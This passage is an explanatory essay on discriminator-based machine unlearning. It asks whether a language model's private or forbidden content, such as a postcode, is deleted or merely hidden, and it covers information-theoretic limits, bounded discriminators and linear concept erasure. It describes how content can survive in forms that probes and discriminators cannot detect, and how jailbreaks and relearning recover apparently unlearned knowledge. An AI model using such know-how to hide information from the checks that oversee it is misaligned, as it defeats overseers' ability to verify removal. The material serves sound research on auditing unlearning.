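# Training against a discriminator to remove forbidden content: is it hidden or deleted?

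## Forbidden content, discriminators and three different comparisons

Machine unlearning tries to remove something from a neural network after training. Developers want this when a model recites a copyrighted song, gives out personal data or writes abuse. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) describes the goal as an output close to what retraining from scratch without the chosen examples would give. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper edits. One family of edits uses a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish how the model handles forbidden material from how it handles harmless material. The model is trained at the same time to make the classifier fail. When the classifier can only guess, the forbidden content may be gone, or it may remain in the network in a form that this classifier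 cannot detect. The question is which has happened, and how anyone could tell.

Suppose a company trains a language model on web pages, one of which gives a private person's home postcode. The model completes her address correctly when prompted with her name. She asks the company to remove it.

### Weights, representations and outputs

A neural network is a calculation that runs in layers and uses adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a minimal version with one hidden layer and one output layer. The hidden layer multiplies the input by a grid of weights, adds a few more weights and converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. The output layer does a similar calculation on those results and turns them into probabilities. The hidden layer's output, a list of numbers, is the network's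 representation of the input. A large language model has dozens of layers and computes a representation at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). It outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong an answer was. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and an update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

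Nobody can simply delete the postcode from the model's weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that a model is not a database and that there is no clean way to find and delete one specific piece of information in its parameters. Given the woman's name, the company's weights produce a representation from which the last layer assigns high probability to the characters of her postcode. Given a soup recipe, the same weights may produce a representation with no trace of her. Because the representation changes with the prompt while the weights stay the same, failing to find her postcode in one representation doesn't show that it is gone from the weights.

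The usual procedure starts by splitting the training data. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, here the web page with the address. The retain set holds the examples on which the model should behave as before. The forget set is easy to confuse with the forbidden content, which may also appear elsewhere in the training data. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus support that behaviour. When they built forget sets by simple text matching, unlearning often suppressed the song or book only weakly. If the postcode also appears in a scanned parish newsletter, a forget set containing only the web page misses that copy.

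### The adversarial game

The idea of training against a discriminator comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into, say, a picture of a handwritten digit. A discriminator receives a mix of real and generated pictures and outputs the probability that each one is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between one or more updates that make the discriminator more accurate and one update to the generator that makes the discriminator make more mistakes. They proved that under ideal conditions, with networks of unlimited capacity and an optimal discriminator after every round, the generated pictures end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half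 for every picture.

Ganin and colleagues moved the game inside a single network for domain adaptation. For example, a developer has labelled film reviews and wants a classifier that also works on unlabelled book reviews. In their network, a feature extractor turns a review into a representation, a label predictor predicts the sentiment from it, and a discriminator (they call it a domain classifier) predicts from the same representation whether the review was about a film or a book. The feature extractor is trained to make the label predictor more accurate and the discriminator less accurate.

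One update goes like this. A batch of texts passes through the feature extractor, and both other parts compute their answers and their losses. The gradient of the discriminator's loss then flows backwards, first through the discriminator, whose weights move so as to lower that loss. Between the discriminator and the feature extractor sits the gradient reversal layer. On the way forward it does nothing; on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient. The feature extractor therefore moves in the direction that makes the discriminator worse, while the ordinary gradient from the label predictor keeps pulling it towards good answers. Write f, t and d for the weights of the feature extractor, the task part and the discriminator, T and D for the task loss and the discriminator's loss, μ for the step size and λ for the weight on the adversarial part. The three updates are then:

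f ← f − μ (∂T/∂f − λ ∂D/∂f)

t ← t − μ ∂T/∂t

d ← d − μλ ∂D/∂d

The method depends on the minus sign inside the first bracket. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had already described the gradient reversal layer, which multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

In a small example with no task loss, λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the feature extractor is a single weight w = 2. A forbidden text enters as +1 and a benign text as −1, so their representations are +2 and −2. The discriminator multiplies each representation by its own weight u = 1 and converts the result into a probability that the text is forbidden, which is 0.88 for the forbidden text and 0.12 for the benign one. The discriminator's update raises u to about 1.02, which makes its predictions slightly sharper. The reversal lowers w to 1.988, which moves the two representations closer together. Without it,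 w would rise to 2.012 and push them further apart.

At w = 0, the two texts would look identical and no discriminator could do better than chance. But the representation would then contain no information about either text, which is why the task loss is needed. The updates in this toy example don't settle at zero, because u has grown by the time w reaches it. So w overshoots, and the two values keep cycling. Real adversarial training can be unstable in the same way.

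In unlearning, the retain set supplies the task loss, and the discriminator's two groups involve the forbidden content in some way instead of being films and books. The original method was meant to mix two domains together while keeping the information about class. In one demonstration, Ganin and colleagues trained a network on labelled points forming two interlocking crescents and an unlabelled copy rotated by 35 degrees. Afterwards, a projection of the hidden layer showed the rotated points spread evenly among the originals, and the network still assigned every point in both sets to the right crescent. A discriminator puts pressure on the distinction it was trained to draw, and the rest of the loss determines what happens to other information.

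### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Papers on unlearning use the word for at least three comparisons, and the postcode comes out differently in each.

One comparison is between forbidden and benign text inside a single model. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compares toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt, token by token. For the postcode, the prompt might be "She lives at", the forbidden continuation her real address and the benign one a polite refusal. Training succeeds when the discriminator cannot tell which continuation a representation came from. Someone could detect a failure with a probe, a classifier trained afterwards on the finished model's representations to predict the label "forbidden". That label carries only one bit of information, while a British postcode, one of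 nearly two million, carries about twenty. The model was never trained against a content decoder, meaning a probe that tries to read out the postcode itself.

Another comparison is between the forgotten examples and examples the model never saw. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, train image classifiers this way, with a discriminator that separates the forget set from fresh images of the same kind. In our example, the model should process the woman's page as it would any similar page it had not read. The relevant observer uses membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour or representations whether a given example was in its training data. That is a real privacy concern, but it is about the page, not the postcode. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove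 Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that membership inference measures how likely it is that a data point was absent from training, and reveals little about whether a particular fact is absent from the model. The observer could judge the page unread even though the model still has the postcode from the parish newsletter. If the postcode has been removed, the observer could still detect the page from its other paragraphs.

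The remaining comparison is between the edited model and a control that the company trains from scratch without any page that mentions the address. The test is whether anyone can tell the two models apart. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) turn this test into a cryptographic game. They hold that if no efficient adversary can tell the models apart, the method has deleted all information about the forget set.

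A retrained control may still guess part of the forbidden content. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed a hundred images of one class from the training data of two image classifiers and retrained them. The new networks got only 15.3% and 19.3% of the removed images wrong, because they had learned the class from its other members. A control for the postcode would likewise guess the first half, which identifies the postal district, from the woman's home town. An edited model that did not produce even that half would stand out. Golatkar and colleagues use the term "Streisand effect" for the way clumsy forgetting can make the forgotten examples more noticeable.

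Matching the control can also mean adding something to the model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) gives a construction in which removing an arbitrarily small share of the data makes retraining learn a feature that the original model never had. The control may also produce the forbidden content itself. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman, which might still draw something that looks like him. Similarly, if the woman's street appears in other documents, a capable model could work out her postcode from a public address list without having seen the page. This counts as success by the standard of the retrained control, though the woman may disagree.

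### Outputs, representations and weights as places to look

Each comparison also depends on what the observer can access. Someone using a chat window sees only the model's outputs, while someone who has downloaded the model can also inspect its internals and train it further.

Some of these places are more informative than others. Golatkar and colleagues prove that no readout computed from the weights can separate an edited model from its control better than the weights themselves do, because processing the weights cannot add information. Sepahvand and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that comparing two models by their losses can therefore make the removal look more complete than comparing their weights would. Comparing losses is also far easier, because two networks can hold the same neurons in a different order and compute identical answers while their weights look unrelated as lists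 of numbers.

Only the comparison with a control model can detect a difference in the weights. When a discriminator compares forbidden with benign text, or forgotten with unseen pages, the same weights process both, so any difference has to appear in representations or outputs. Failing to find one there can wrongly suggest that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger cite models edited with RMU, a method that scrambles the internal activations on harmful prompts. Probes on those activations reach only low accuracy, yet jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) still extract the knowledge.

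### Deletion as a cost of recovery

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, sort methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or to suppress its effects, and report growing evidence that many of the removal methods behave like suppression. Telling the two apart requires a definition of removal that does not depend on the model's outputs. Deeb and Roger offer a strict definition, under which the distribution of the weights after unlearning does not depend on the true answer. If the page had listed another postcode, the edited weights should follow the same distribution as they do now. In their notation, the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer is zero. They restrict this definition to facts that nobody could guess, so it fits the second half of the postcode better than the first.

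The working definition of deletion is that the weights no longer hold the content, so recovering it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A company can measure this, whereas it cannot go back and see what would have happened with a different postcode on the page. Golatkar and colleagues used a version of this test, retraining each edited network on the forgotten data and counting the passes needed. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an "Anamnesis Index" based on the same relearning time, where a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

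Deeb and Roger object that relearning time means little without a reliable baseline, and that some methods only slow further training, which would look like deletion. Retraining on a single postcode also gives the model the answer. Deeb and Roger therefore train on some facts and test on others. One of their datasets pairs random names with random birth years, so learning one person's birth year doesn't help the model predict another's.

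It is an open question whether training until the discriminator fails makes recovering the postcode as hard as teaching it from scratch.

The model's silence on a subject doesn't show whether its knowledge was hidden or deleted, because it is easy to silence a model without deleting what it knows. Golatkar and colleagues included a baseline they called Hiding, in which they took a network that recognised ten celebrities and removed the row of the final layer that scored one of them. Its errors almost perfectly matched those of the retrained control. Both got every picture of the removed person wrong and every training picture of the other nine right, and their test errors were 18.2% and 18.4%. But all the earlier layers were unchanged, and the simple baselines, unlike the control, quickly regained perfect performance on the forgotten pictures. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for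 Large Language Models (2025)* reports that emphasising keywords in the prompt can similarly revive knowledge that a language model had apparently lost, and that methods which resist this tend to damage the model more widely.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested image classifiers after twelve kinds of unlearning, many of which had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. They took the features specific to that class from the original model, amplified the difference tenfold and inserted them into a middle layer of the edited model. In the classifier unlearned by training on random labels, this raised accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class (birds) from 0% to 100%. I read this result a little more narrowly than they do. Because the features came from the original model, the test shows that the edited model's later layers can still act on them, but it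 is weaker evidence that the edited model still produces them.

Recovering forgotten content can also take more training than learning it for the first time. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with retrained controls after the same amount of further training on the forgotten class. The unlearned models recovered less of the class than the control did when it was handwritten digits, but all of them recovered more when it was celebrity faces. The models' behavior immediately after unlearning was not enough to predict which result would occur.

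## What the mathematics says a fooled discriminator proves

A company can train its model until the discriminator outputs one half for every representation. If no other discriminator could do better, a theorem guarantees that the representation carries no information about whether the text was forbidden or benign. Real discriminators don't meet that condition. Even if one did, the guarantee covers only the forbidden-or-benign label, so the representation may still contain the woman's postcode.

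### The best possible discriminator

Write z for a representation, p(z) for the probability that a forbidden text produces it, and q(z) for the probability that a benign text does. The discriminator receives equal numbers of both kinds of text. For each z it outputs a, its estimate of the probability that the text was forbidden. The contribution of z to the average loss is then

−½ [p(z) log a + q(z) log(1 − a)]

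The derivative with respect to a is zero when p(z)/a = q(z)/(1 − a), which gives the best output:

a = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for real and generated pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies it with the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible use of the evidence. Substituting it into the loss and adding up over all z gives

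lowest average loss = log 2 − JS(p, q)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, let m = (p + q)/2 be an even mixture of the two groups. Then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

and KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(z)/m(z)) over the representations of forbidden texts. JS is zero when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they never overlap.

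A discriminator that always answers one half has a loss of log 2, so JS measures how much the best discriminator improves on guessing. JS also equals the mutual information between the representation z and the label, which is how much learning z reduces uncertainty about the label on average.

Suppose there are only two representations, A and B. Three quarters of forbidden texts produce A, and three quarters of benign texts produce B. The best discriminator outputs 0.75 at A and 0.25 at B. Its average loss is 0.56 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.69 for guessing. The representation therefore carries 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits, of information about the label.

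If no possible discriminator beats guessing, JS is zero and p equals q. No amount of computing power can then recover the label from z or from anything the network computes from z alone.

"Beats guessing" has to refer to the loss, because accuracy can hide a difference when the groups are unequal. Suppose there are 90 benign texts and 10 forbidden ones, and that 18 of the benign texts and 8 of the forbidden ones map to A, while the rest map to B. With or without the representation, the discriminator's most accurate rule is to always answer "benign", which is right 90% of the time. Yet a text at A has a 31% chance of being forbidden, while a text at B has a chance of under 3%.

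An exact match may also make the model too much less useful. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, trained image representations to hide one attribute while keeping another. They point out that both goals can reach their optimum when the attributes are independent, such as age and gender, but not when they are related, such as gender and having a beard. The same conflict arises for a language model that must still recognise abuse to moderate it. The weight on the adversarial term then determines how much information about the label remains in the representation.

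### The label is not the content

Suppose there are four forbidden items, each a different person's postcode, and four benign items. The model has only four possible representations, numbered 1 to 4, and each is used for exactly one postcode and one benign item. Then p and q are both ¼ everywhere, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, and the representation holds 0 bits about the label. But someone who knows that the text was forbidden, perhaps because they wrote the prompt, can tell from representation 3 that it was the third postcode. The representation therefore holds all log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about which postcode it was.

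The arithmetic works the same way in general. Since every item has a fixed label, the information about the item splits exactly into two terms:

I(item; z) = I(label; z) + I(item; z | label)

In the example, this becomes 2 = 0 + 2. Training against the discriminator penalizes only the first term. If each British postcode had a separate representation, the first term could still be zero while the second was about twenty bits.

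To use those bits, a content decoder has to map each representation to its postcode. It can learn this mapping from some postcodes and apply it to others only if the code is regular, for instance if certain coordinates always stand for the first character. The discriminator's loss does nothing to prevent such a code.

A related problem affects the argument for using this kind of training on language models at all. In their 2026 paper on toxic text, Sepahvand and colleagues argue informally that it should change what a model writes. If a prompt's toxic and harmless continuations have the same last-layer representations, they must also have the same next-token probabilities. This reasoning applies only if each toxic continuation matches its own harmless counterpart. However, their discriminator receives the representation of one token at a time, without the counterpart, so it can only enforce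 a match between the overall distributions of toxic and harmless representations.

In the four-number example, if the first postcode's partner is at 2, the second's at 3, the third's at 4 and the fourth's at 1, the discriminator still outputs one half everywhere, even though no postcode matches its partner.

This gap would close if the representation identified the prompt in the same way for both kinds of text, because equal overall distributions would then imply equal distributions for each prompt. The loss that preserves behaviour on harmless text somewhat encourages keeping the prompt readable there, but neither loss requires it to be readable in the same way on forbidden text.

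The same difficulty arises in domain adaptation. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, warn that matching the features of two domains can pair the wrong clusters, such as positive film reviews with negative book reviews. They multiply every feature by every class probability and give the discriminator all the products. The averages of these products contain a separate mean for each class, unlike the averages of the features alone. An equivalent for unlearning would give the discriminator the prompt along with the representation.

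### Discriminators of limited size

Everything so far assumed an ideal discriminator. A real one is a network with a fixed number of weights, often a small one with two layers, and it may fail only because the information is in a form it can't use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer's abilities. Let V be the family of predictors the observer may use, such as all two-layer networks of a given size. The V-entropy of a label Y given a representation Z is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach:

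H_V(Y | Z) = lowest average of −log f[Z](Y), over all f in V

The V-information is the improvement over having no representation:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z)

V must include predictors that ignore Z and give a constant answer, so V-information can't fall below zero. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, training against a discriminator amounts to minimising V-information about the label, with V given by the discriminator's architecture. When V contains only linear classifiers, zero V-information is linear guardedness, which the linear erasure methods aim to achieve.

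Their main illustration is encryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original for someone with unlimited computing power, but almost none for an observer who can only read plain text. Decrypting it creates usable information for that observer. Processing never increases ordinary mutual information, which is the fact behind Golatkar and colleagues' proof about weights and readouts. But it can greatly increase the information a limited observer can use, and the later layers of a network do this kind of further processing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation with a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

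This can happen without any cryptography. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. Forbidden texts produce (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and benign texts produce (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), all equally often. A linear classifier that converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability can't get a lower loss than guessing, so its V-information is zero. A predictor that multiplies the coordinates gets every label right, so its V-information is one bit.

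Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens with trained networks. Using three datasets common in fairness research (census records, credit applications and health records), they trained representations to hide attributes such as gender or age from one of three kinds of adversary: a method that compares each case with its neighbours in the training data, a two-layer network or a three-layer network. They then attacked every representation with all three kinds. The kind a representation had been trained against usually extracted the least from it. In one case, a two-layer network reached an AUC of 0.857 on a representation trained against the neighbour method. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) These are small tabular datasets, but changing the adversary's architecture was enough to expose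 the failure.

One clear advantage of V-information over the ideal is that a company can measure it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating it from n examples, and for typical families the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A finite dataset can therefore support the claim that no two-layer network of a given size can predict the label, although it is much harder to support the claim that no discriminator of any kind can.

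Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) show in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the divergence measured on samples can be very different from the divergence between the underlying distributions. They compare a high-dimensional bell curve with a finite list of points drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, the largest possible value, because an unlimited discriminator can check whether a point is on the list.

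A limited discriminator can't keep such a list. Arora and colleagues measure how well it can distinguish two distributions by the largest difference it can produce between its average outputs on them. They prove that for discriminators with n weights, a random sample of n/ε² points, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, will almost certainly come within ε of the full distribution by this measure. More samples don't help the discriminator, because the limit is its number of weights.

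In unlearning, benign texts might fill a whole region of representation space, while forbidden texts land only on a fixed list of points inside it, one for each postcode. For a discriminator with 10,000 weights and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is one million points. This is a very rough guide because the theorem leaves its constant unspecified, but a list of Britain's nearly two million postcodes is about that long. The discriminator would do little better than guessing, and the representation would still identify the postcode.

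Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) prove in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that discriminators with a single neuron are enough to identify a distribution. If the average outputs on two distributions agree exactly for every setting of the weights, the distributions are the same. This result is compatible with that of Arora and colleagues, despite seeming to conflict with it, because Arora and colleagues allow the averages to differ by up to ε, and a tiny difference in average output can correspond to a very large difference between distributions.

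A discriminator's average output can also differ between forbidden and benign texts without lowering its loss. In the two-coordinate example, a neuron that adds the coordinates, adds 1 and converts the result to a probability has an average output of 0.61 on forbidden texts and 0.73 on benign ones, yet no classifier of that form has a lower loss than guessing. A training loss near log 2 is therefore far from proof of the exact agreement that Zhang and colleagues require.

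Making the discriminator bigger helps against a given hiding place, but there may be no practical size that is big enough. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, rely on a standard assumption in cryptography. It says that certain simple functions can stretch a short random input into a longer output that no efficient program can distinguish from random. Under that assumption, they prove that a fairly small generator network of fixed depth can produce a distribution far from its target while no discriminator of polynomial size detects this. (Polynomial size means that the network grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. They also limit how sharply its output can change.)

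This result and the one by Arora and colleagues prove that such distributions exist, but neither shows that gradient descent would find one while unlearning a postcode. I expect the milder failure that Xu and colleagues observed to be much more common than anything resembling encryption.

### When the discriminator does worse than chance

The gradient reversal layer trains the model to raise the discriminator's loss, which can rise well above the loss from guessing. In the toy example from the previous section, a forbidden text had the representation w, a benign text had −w, and the discriminator multiplied either one by u. Suppose training has moved w past zero to −1 while u is 2. The discriminator now gives the forbidden text a 0.12 probability of being forbidden and the benign text 0.88. It is wrong about both, and its loss is 2.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Under the model's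 training objective, this is better than a perfect match between the two representations, even though reversing the discriminator's answers would get every label right.

Less extreme cases also leak information. With two equal groups, a discriminator that is right 30% of the time becomes right 70% of the time if someone reverses its answers, so the representation contains at least 0.12 bits of information about the label.

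This happens when the discriminator lags behind the model. It can't happen in the idealised game, where the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the model and its loss never exceeds log 2. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes a related cycle in training with swapped labels. When both groups' representations can change, the discriminator can respond to a good match by flipping the sign of its prediction, and the two sides oscillate. *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) warns that the reversal method can settle on trivial features that merely flip the discriminator's predictions.

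One remedy is to train the model towards an output of one half instead of towards a high loss. Tzeng and colleagues describe such a "domain confusion" loss, which compares the discriminator's output with an even split:

−½ log a − ½ log(1 − a)

This is lowest at a = ½, where its gradient is zero. But in the toy example, when the discriminator outputs ½, the reversed gradient still pushes each representation with a strength of u/2, so the model keeps changing unless u is zero.

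Roy and Boddeti make a similar case for labels with more than two values. Suppose the correct label is the first of three categories. An adversary that outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) gives that category the same probability as one that outputs (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), so the usual loss is the same for both. The uneven output is more informative, with an entropy of 1.46 bits compared with 1.58 for the even one. Roy and Boddeti therefore train the representation to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output. Either remedy stops the overshoot, but when this discriminator outputs one half, the forbidden content could still be in any of the hiding places above.

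### Other layers and other prompts

The guarantee applies to the representations the discriminator received. In their work on toxic text, Sepahvand and colleagues attach the discriminator to the last transformer block, just before the linear map that turns a representation into a score for each possible next token. If the representations of the two kinds of text matched perfectly there, the scores would match too, because the same map is applied to both. The representations in earlier layers could still differ, and someone who has downloaded the model can read those directly.

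Putting the discriminator at a middle layer creates a different problem, because later layers of a transformer combine the representations of several tokens. Suppose each token's representation is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two particular tokens have the same sign in forbidden texts and opposite signs in benign texts. A discriminator that receives one token at a time does no better than chance, but a later layer that multiplies the two representations recovers the label every time.

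The distributions p and q also depend on which prompts the company used. In the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues, the best discriminator's output is undefined at points where p and q are both zero. A jailbreak, or the same question in Welsh, may produce a representation at one of these points, and a match between p and q on the training prompts doesn't limit what the model does with it. Further training changes the weights, which changes p and q even for the original prompts.

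### How much a representation can hold while the output reveals almost nothing

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) quantify the gap between a language model's output and the representation it is computed from. Here C is the prompt and the text so far, R is the last layer's representation, Z is the next token, and S is the sensitive content, such as a postcode. The model computes R from C, multiplies R by a matrix W (and adds a constant) to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

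Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model can therefore move R in some directions with little effect on what it writes. The theorem calls a direction v "ε-insensitive" if one unit of movement along v changes all the scores by the same amount, give or take ε. It then splits the representation into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average representation, μ is the part of the position along v that depends on the sensitive content (no longer the step size), ζ is noise along v with variance τ², and ξ is whatever lies at right angles to v. The theorem gives one bound for the output and one for the representation:

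I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which means the variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same entropy.

The output bound comes from replacing one secret with another. If the swap moves μ by δ, each score changes by at most ε|δ|, apart from the shift common to all scores, so the KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities is at most ½ε²δ². For two secrets drawn independently, the average of δ² is twice the variance of μ, which gives the bound. An observer who measures the representation R along v alone obtains μ plus Gaussian noise. The second bound is a lower limit on how much that measurement reveals.

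If μ is Gaussian with variance 4, then N(μ) is also 4. With τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output reveals at most 0.01² × 4 = 0.0004 nats about the secret, so a discriminator that received only outputs would get almost no information about it. The representation holds at least ½ log 5, or about 0.80 nats, which is about two thousand times as much. One such direction holds little more than a bit, so a postcode would need about eighteen independent directions.

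The theorem assumes that ζ is Gaussian and that both ζ and ξ are independent of the prompt and the secret. No ordinary network strictly meets these assumptions, because it computes R from the prompt without randomness, so the "noise" depends on the prompt too. The result is best read as describing an idealised model with real noise.

The two bounds also differ slightly in scope. The first covers only what the output adds for someone who already has the prompt, while the second includes anything the prompt gives away. This difference is easy to remove in the idealised model, because the same proof works without fixing the prompt and gives the same limit of ε² Var(μ) on everything the output reveals.

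The assumption that μ varies continuously is more awkward. If the secret comes from a finite list, as a postcode does, the entropy power is zero and the second bound gives no guarantee, but a direct calculation shows that the gap remains. Suppose a yes-or-no secret sets μ to +2 or −2 with equal probability, which again gives a variance of 4, and the noise is the same as before. Someone who reads the sign of the position along v is right 97.7% of the time and so gains at least 0.84 bits. The limit on the output is still 0.0004 nats.

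Reisizadeh and colleagues stress that ε depends on W while μ depends on the layers before it, so training can reduce ε without changing μ. The theorem doesn't establish how often unlearning does this. In one of their examples, they ask Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After each of three unlearning methods, the model gave a wrong year, but a content decoder trained on layer 28 produced the right one, 2005. Their own method, PARS, trains the model against decoders of this kind. Layer 28 is three layers before the last, so the layers in between, and not only W, could have suppressed the answer.

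## Proofs about linear erasure: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

If the discriminator is a linear classifier, a company can calculate an edit to the representations after which no linear classifier has a lower loss than guessing. It then doesn't have to train an opponent, which might be too weak. Such edits are called concept erasure. Researchers developed them mostly to stop classifiers from using a person's gender, so gender is the concept in most of the experiments. For the company with the postcode, the concept would be the label "forbidden" or "benign".

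Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Over all texts, each has mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance (here the average of their product) is 1. Half the texts are forbidden, with label z = +1, and half are benign, with z = −1. The covariance with the label is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so forbidden texts average (1, 0) and benign texts average (−1, 0). An erasure method should make the label unreadable and otherwise change the representation as little as possible.

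### INLP: remove a direction and repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Find the classifier's nullspace, which contains every vector x for which w·x = 0.
3. Replace each representation with the nearest point in the nullspace. This is an orthogonal projection, and it makes the classifier useless.
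4. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

In the two-number example, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). Although x₂ is uncorrelated with the label, the classifier uses it because subtracting some of x₂ cancels variation in x₁ unrelated to the label. Projecting onto the nullspace leaves only the direction (1, 2). Forbidden and benign texts still have different averages along that direction, so INLP needs a second round, which removes (1, 2) as well and leaves nothing of the representation.

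Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the damage is less drastic. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors, which represent each English word as a fixed list of numbers. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, attribute INLP's many rounds to the classifier it used, a support vector machine. Its direction depends mainly on the points near the border between the two groups. They project once, removing the component along the difference between the two group means, and match what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds on the same word vectors. In the example, the difference is (2, 0), so their method returns (0, x₂).

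### R-LACE: a game against a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, turn the search for the right direction into a version of the adversarial game. The classifier has weights θ, and its opponent is an orthogonal projection P that may remove only k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total of loss(z, θ·Px)

Ganin and colleagues used the same game inside a network, but here P replaces the whole feature extractor. For linear regression, the game can be solved exactly by removing the direction of the covariance with the label, which again gives (0, x₂) in the example.

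Classification has no such formula, and the set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It cycles through a gradient step that improves the classifier, a gradient step that changes P to make the classifier worse, and a step that moves P back to the nearest point of the Fantope.

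R-LACE makes much smaller edits than INLP. On representations of short biographies from BERT, a language model from 2018, a linear classifier predicted the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one dimension with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group, while accuracy at predicting the subject's profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to reduce gender accuracy as much, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. But on word vectors edited with R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender correctly more than 90% of the time, and Ravfogel and colleagues advise passing the edited vectors only to linear classifiers.

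### Why equal means are enough

A concept is linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (This is zero V-information for linear classifiers, extended to losses other than the logarithmic one.) *LEACE* (2023) proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The concept is linearly guarded.
- Every class has the same mean representation.
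- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

If every class has the same mean and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor gives each text a score b + w·x, so the average score of a class with mean m is b + w·m. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score. Since the classes have the same mean, they also have the same average score, and a constant predictor that always outputs that score does at least as well as the linear one.

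For the converse, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small change in the weights would help. Let y be 1 for forbidden texts and 0 for benign ones, and let π be the share of forbidden texts. The best constant guess is the probability π. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to w at w = 0 is the average of (π − y)x, which equals

−Cov(x, y) = −π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀)

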